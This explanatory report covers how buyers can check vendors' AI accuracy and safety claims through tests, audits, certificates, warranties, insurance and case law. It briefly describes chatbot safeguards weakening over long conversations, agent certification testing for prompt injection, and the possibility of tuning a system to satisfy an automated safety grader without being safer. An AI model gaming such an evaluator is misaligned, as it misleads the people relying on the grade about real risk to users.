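In the same data, human checks let most non-existent references through. An estimated 78.8% got past the moderators of the preprint site arXiv, who don't systematically check reference lists. When preprints on bioRxiv later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there.

None of these rates measures the accuracy of an AI product, because they include references that people found themselves and leave out invented ones that authors caught before posting the paper. Finished papers can therefore have a low error rate even if the tool behind some of their references is poor. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they supplied. A hospital could still use the method by measuring errors in its notes before and after it introduces an AI note-taker.

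### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then after many messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI learned of this weakness from experience with real users, and tests made of single questions can't reveal it. The company also acknowledged that its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

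OpenAI has changed ChatGPT several times since. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. Its later *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that responses falling short of the company's standards had dropped by 65–80%. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. It has also developed tests that simulate long conversations.

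OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the rates before or after, so readers can't tell whether the new rate for suicide and self-harm is 60% or 99%. If the first figure means 50% more safe responses, the earlier version responded safely in at most two-thirds of those tests, because a 50% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. The tests were deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary conversations.

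Conversation length would matter even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to one risky message in 1,000, and the errors are independent. A user who sends 200 such messages has an 18% chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer. If the safeguards do weaken, the rate at the 200th message is higher than one in 1,000, and a test of opening messages can't show how much higher. Young's comparison of ten guardrails used only single messages, as many benchmarks do. Those results can support a claim about single messages, but a company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers, as the states suing OpenAI say it did, needs to test whole conversations and report the results by length.

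A separate filter that checks each message on its own doesn't become less reliable as the conversation grows, but it can't connect a harmless-looking question about medicines with something the user wrote an hour earlier. OpenAI likewise says of its own model that an ordinary request can mean something different after signs of distress. A guardrail vendor should therefore state how much of the conversation its filter checks.

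### How evidence goes out of date

OpenAI's August 2025 statement is now old evidence, because the default model and its safeguards have both changed. The company's May 2026 results will become outdated in the same way. Some of them apply to GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time.

A newer model isn't always more accurate. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so false citations per document rose even more than the rate did.

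Suppose a company had built a drafting tool on the default model, measured a 1.23% rate of invented citations in 2024 and left that figure on its website. By the end of 2025, the tool could have been inventing citations five times as often, even if the company had not changed its code. The company and its customers might not know, because model updates often arrive without notice. A vendor can reduce this risk by staying on one model version, but only until the developer withdraws it.

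Evidence can also go out of date when the product stays the same but people use it differently. A hospital that tested an AI note-taker in cardiology may start using it in paediatrics, and doctors who have seen a hundred good notes may read the next one less carefully.

Incident records arrive late. The lawyer in *Farris* filed his main brief on 21 October 2025, the court's opinion followed in April 2026, and the case's entry in the AI Incident Database (2026), a public list of harm involving AI, dates from July. A product version released in January could therefore have a clean public record all summer only because nobody had finished reporting its errors. A lack of reported incidents is weakest as evidence for the newest version, which is usually the one on sale.

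Automated checks can shorten the delay, since a vendor of legal tools could check a sample of its output every week. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested caught 84.4% of hallucinated citations in their benchmark. But judging by its F1 score of 55%, roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong, so people would still have to review them.

A vendor should rerun the test behind each advertised figure whenever the product version, the settings or the type of customer changes. It can look for unannounced changes by having people grade a fresh random sample each month. If a sample of 300 notes normally contains about six errors, chance alone would produce 15 or more only about once in 700 months. A vendor that sees 15 should stop using the old figure until it finds the cause. A sample of 300 will almost always miss a fatal error that occurs once in 100,000 notes, so the vendor also needs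 to make errors easy for doctors to report, ideally with a button in the note.

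## Audits, certificates, warranties and disclaimers

Vendors hold most of the records that would support their claims, and buyers rarely see them. An auditor can inspect those records for the buyer, and a vendor that promises compensation has a financial reason to get its figures right. Texas let Pieces hire an independent auditor instead of disclosing its method, but the FTC declined to require outside tests of Workado. The value of an audit or a guarantee depends on what the auditor examined and how much the vendor stands to lose.

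### Audits of how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. To earn a certificate, a company must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records, and an outside auditor checks that it does. Suppose a guardrail vendor's policy is to test every new version before release. The auditor picks three releases and finds a test report and a manager's signature for each. The vendor can pass this part of the audit even if its filter missed 30% of harmful prompts in those tests, as long as the vendor has recorded that risk and decided how to handle it.

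In 2024, AWS obtained a certificate that covers Amazon Bedrock and other services. The certificate supports a claim that AWS runs Bedrock under a recognised management system, but not the claim that its filter "blocks up to 88% of harmful content".

According to iTeh, which sells standards documents, ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers' competence, impartiality and conflicts of interest. These requirements make it more likely that an auditor checked the management system properly, but the audit still doesn't test the product.

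The safety testing company UL Solutions sells a service, *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification*, that offers to verify marketing claims in areas such as model development and security, using a benchmark that rates transparency. A good rating could support a vendor's claim that it is open about how it built its model. It would not support a claim that the model rarely hallucinates, because a vendor can be open about a product that hallucinates often.

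### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 applies to a particular AI agent rather than a whole company. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's founders came from organisations including Anthropic and the consultancy McKinsey, and that one of Anthropic's founders invested in the startup.

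Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC then reviews the vendor's policies, safeguards and tests, and helps it fix any gaps. AIUC also tests the agent for risks including hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks and harmful outputs. Finally, an audit firm such as Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. If it does, AIUC issues the certificate and retests the agent every quarter.

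Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. This examines the product much more directly than a policy review does, but it doesn't produce an error rate for ordinary use, because the prompts are designed to cause failures.

The standard requires an outside test for hallucinations at least every three months. The description on myctrl.tools, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, sets no maximum hallucination rate, so an agent that hallucinates in 2% of answers and one that hallucinates in 8% could both meet the requirement. However, the vendor must keep a report of the results, and a buyer can ask for it.

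The arrangement has some conflicts of interest. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor, and AIUC accredits the audit firms. Schellman says it doesn't advise the vendors it audits, which is a useful separation. But AIUC helps vendors prepare, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. ISO's general rules bar a body that certifies management systems from consulting on the systems it certifies.

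AIUC also has a reason to be strict, because its business includes insurance for AI agents, and lenient tests would lead to more claims. In the 1890s, insurers funded the laboratory that became UL for much the same reason. This incentive depends on the insurance policies, though, and a vendor can hold a certificate without buying one.

A certified vendor can add an AIUC-1 trustmark to its entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. Alpharun, which sells sales coaching software to insurers, banks and healthcare companies, has one such entry. According to the *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, certification covers "a specific AI system or product", so a vendor that certifies one agent and then launches another can't advertise the second as certified.

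Some descriptions of the certificate claim more than others. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, which sells customer service agents, describes a way to assess whether risks "have been tested and managed", which is a fair summary. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by the British certification company BSI, says the certificate helps show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". A hospital could take that to include its own deployment, which the testers may never have seen.

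### How vendors may advertise an AILuminate grade

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes safety grades for chatbots under the name AILuminate and restricts how vendors may advertise their grades. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a vendor that states its grade to name the exact system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and the date it looked up the result. The vendor may compare the grade only with official results from the same version and language, and may not imply that MLCommons endorses the product.

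If AWS followed similar rules for its 88%, readers would know which filter it had tested, on what, and when.

MLCommons also bans vendors from publishing results from its practice tests, so a vendor can't run ten of them and advertise the best result. But the ban also stops a customer who gets a poor result on a practice test from publishing it. Vendors can still use the practice tests to prepare, and the online version uses the same automated evaluator as the official test. A vendor could therefore train its system to produce answers that this evaluator accepts, without making it equally safe by human standards.

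MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the five grades, from Poor to Excellent, depend on a comparison with reference models. In version 1.0, "Very Good" meant fewer than half as many unsafe responses as the reference. If the reference gave unsafe responses to 2% of prompts, a system that did so for 0.9% would earn that grade. A parent who sees "Very Good" on a chatbot can't tell from the grade that the rate is 0.9%.

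MLCommons advises people not to rely on the benchmark alone, and its guidelines disclaim any warranty based on the results. If a chatbot with a good grade harms a customer, the grade gives the customer no claim against MLCommons.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An auditor who sees confidential evidence may not be able to publish it. Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, have tried to address this problem. Their arrangement covers the risks of developing such models, not product accuracy, but a guardrail vendor with confidential test data would face similar choices.

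Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access". Six of them have company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Anthropic's terms as quoted in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

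METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It therefore has less financial reason to please a company than a paid auditor does, but it still needs the company's permission to do the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced with such access, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about fifteen interviews and eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes. METR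 disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that METR reaches its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

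Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. These objections matter more when readers can't see the evidence and have to trust METR's judgement, though they don't show that any of METR's findings are wrong.

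A UK House of Commons committee has asked to see the missing evidence. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the material could help other AI developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A hospital could similarly ask to read a vendor's test records under a confidentiality agreement.

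Auditors also need a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised, cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can more easily check a detection rate that a guardrail vendor advertises from a particular test.

### Guarantees and insurance

A guarantee of accuracy needs a measurement that both sides accept. AWS's service level agreement for Bedrock has one for availability. If the service is available for less than 99.9% of a month, customers can send AWS their records of the failed requests. If AWS confirms the shortfall, they get a credit that starts at 10% of the month's bill. Hallucinations are harder to measure than failed requests, which computers can log automatically, because somebody has to judge whether a sentence is a hallucination.

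Suppose a note-taking vendor guarantees a hospital that no more than 1% of notes will contain a serious error. Each quarter, two clinicians approved by both sides check 300 random notes. If four or more notes with serious errors count as a breach, a vendor whose true error rate is exactly 1% will fail about 35% of the checks by chance. The vendor may therefore insist on a threshold of eight, which would cut its chance of failing to about 1%. But a product with twice the guaranteed error rate would then pass about three quarters of the checks. A larger sample would protect both sides, and the contract should say who pays for it.

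The remedy matters as much as the threshold. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year and each breach earns it a credit of 10% of the quarter's fees, the vendor can lose at most $20,000 a year. Even a vendor that expected to fail every check might offer this guarantee to win the contract. A right for the hospital to cancel and recover a full year's fees would be better evidence of the vendor's confidence. Neither remedy would cover the cost of treating a patient who received the wrong dose.

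An insurer can take on some of this risk. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI systems that miss an agreed level of performance. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that covers legal claims over errors by AI tools. The policy pays only if the insurer judges that the tool has performed worse than initially expected. In the newspaper's example, a chatbot that used to be right 95% of the time falls to 85%. The policy wouldn't cover errors by a chatbot that was right only 85% of the time from the start, or the usual errors of one that stayed at 95%.

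The price of a policy is more informative than its existence, because an insurer can cover a poor product by charging more. If a policy costs $20,000 a year and pays $1 million when a product misses its target, the insurer presumably thinks the yearly chance of a payout is below 2%. Buyers seldom see the premium, but they can ask for it along with the target and the exclusions. They should also check their own insurance, since some general liability policies now exclude claims about generative AI.

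According to the FTC's guidance for small businesses, advertising law requires an advertiser to have proof of its claims even if it offers a money-back guarantee. A refund compensates only the customers who notice the problem and ask for their money back, and many hallucinations go unnoticed.

Under US sales law, an advertised figure can create an express warranty if it is a factual statement that forms part of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "guarantee". Courts differ over how far that law applies to online software. Many contracts also state that the written terms are the whole agreement, which may prevent a buyer such as a hospital from relying on a percentage from the vendor's website.

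### When a warning protects the vendor

Vendors' terms are often much more cautious than their marketing. AWS advertises "provably truthful responses", but under its standard customer agreement it provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they will be error-free. OpenAI's chief executive promoted GPT-5 as a team of experts, but under the company's terms users should not rely on its output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". These terms can limit what a customer recovers under the contract, but they aren't evidence for the company's advertising claims.

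*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a company may be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even when the correct information is elsewhere on its website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that Moffatt could have read the page. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

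OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it. He had also seen OpenAI's general warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and had a copy of the real complaint. Within about an hour and a half he established that the story was false, and he never published it. Among other grounds, the court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault and had no damages he could recover.

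Riehl had specific reasons to doubt the answer he got, while Moffatt had none. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives users some reason for doubt, but not a specific one. It would probably carry more weight with a lawyer who has already caught a tool inventing cases than with one who bought a tool because the vendor advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

Neither the Air Canada case nor *Walters* was about advertising substantiation. The tribunal didn't ask whether Air Canada had tested its chatbot before making claims about it, and the Georgia court didn't decide whether OpenAI had evidence for its marketing. Neither ruling binds the FTC or courts elsewhere. A vendor therefore can't cite *Walters* as authority that a warning makes up for an unsupported accuracy figure.

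### Questions for a vendor

Stanford HAI, a research institute, suggests that policymakers ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Buyers can start with the same questions. If a vendor advertises "99% accurate" and its only record is a test of 500 English prompts on last year's model, a Spanish-speaking clinic can tell within minutes that the test doesn't support the claim for its own use.

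| Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What counts as an error, and is the rate per sentence, answer or document? | The written definition, with examples of borderline cases |
| Which version and settings did you test, and what has changed since? | A dated test report, the settings file and a list of later updates |
| How closely did the test resemble our use? | The sources, languages and mix of the test data, with results for each category |
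| How many outputs did you check, and what were the results? | Raw counts of missed errors, false alarms and refusals |
| Who graded the outputs, and how many errors did they miss? | Grading instructions, agreement between graders and results on planted errors |
| Did any other test give a worse result? | The test plan and a list of every test run, including abandoned ones |
| What has gone wrong in use? | An incident log, with the number of outputs over the same period |
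| Who checked your evidence, and who could edit their report? | The full audit report, the auditor's contract and a list of redactions |
| What do you owe us if the rate is worse than advertised? | The guarantee, any insurance policy and the limits on liability |

The incident log needs enough detail to show whether a past failure could happen to the buyer. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, AIUC recommends classifying incidents by cause, consequence, affected configuration, how and when they were detected, and how the company responded. A hospital could then see, for example, that a product's dosing errors all occurred in telephone consultations, and that the vendor retested the product after fixing the fault.

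A small clinic may not have anyone who can review all these records. It could start by asking for the definition, the raw counts and the tested version, which fit on a page and should already exist if the vendor ran a real test. If the answers affect its decision to buy, the clinic should ask the vendor to attach them to the contract. Otherwise, a clause making the written terms the whole agreement may exclude anything a salesperson put in an email.
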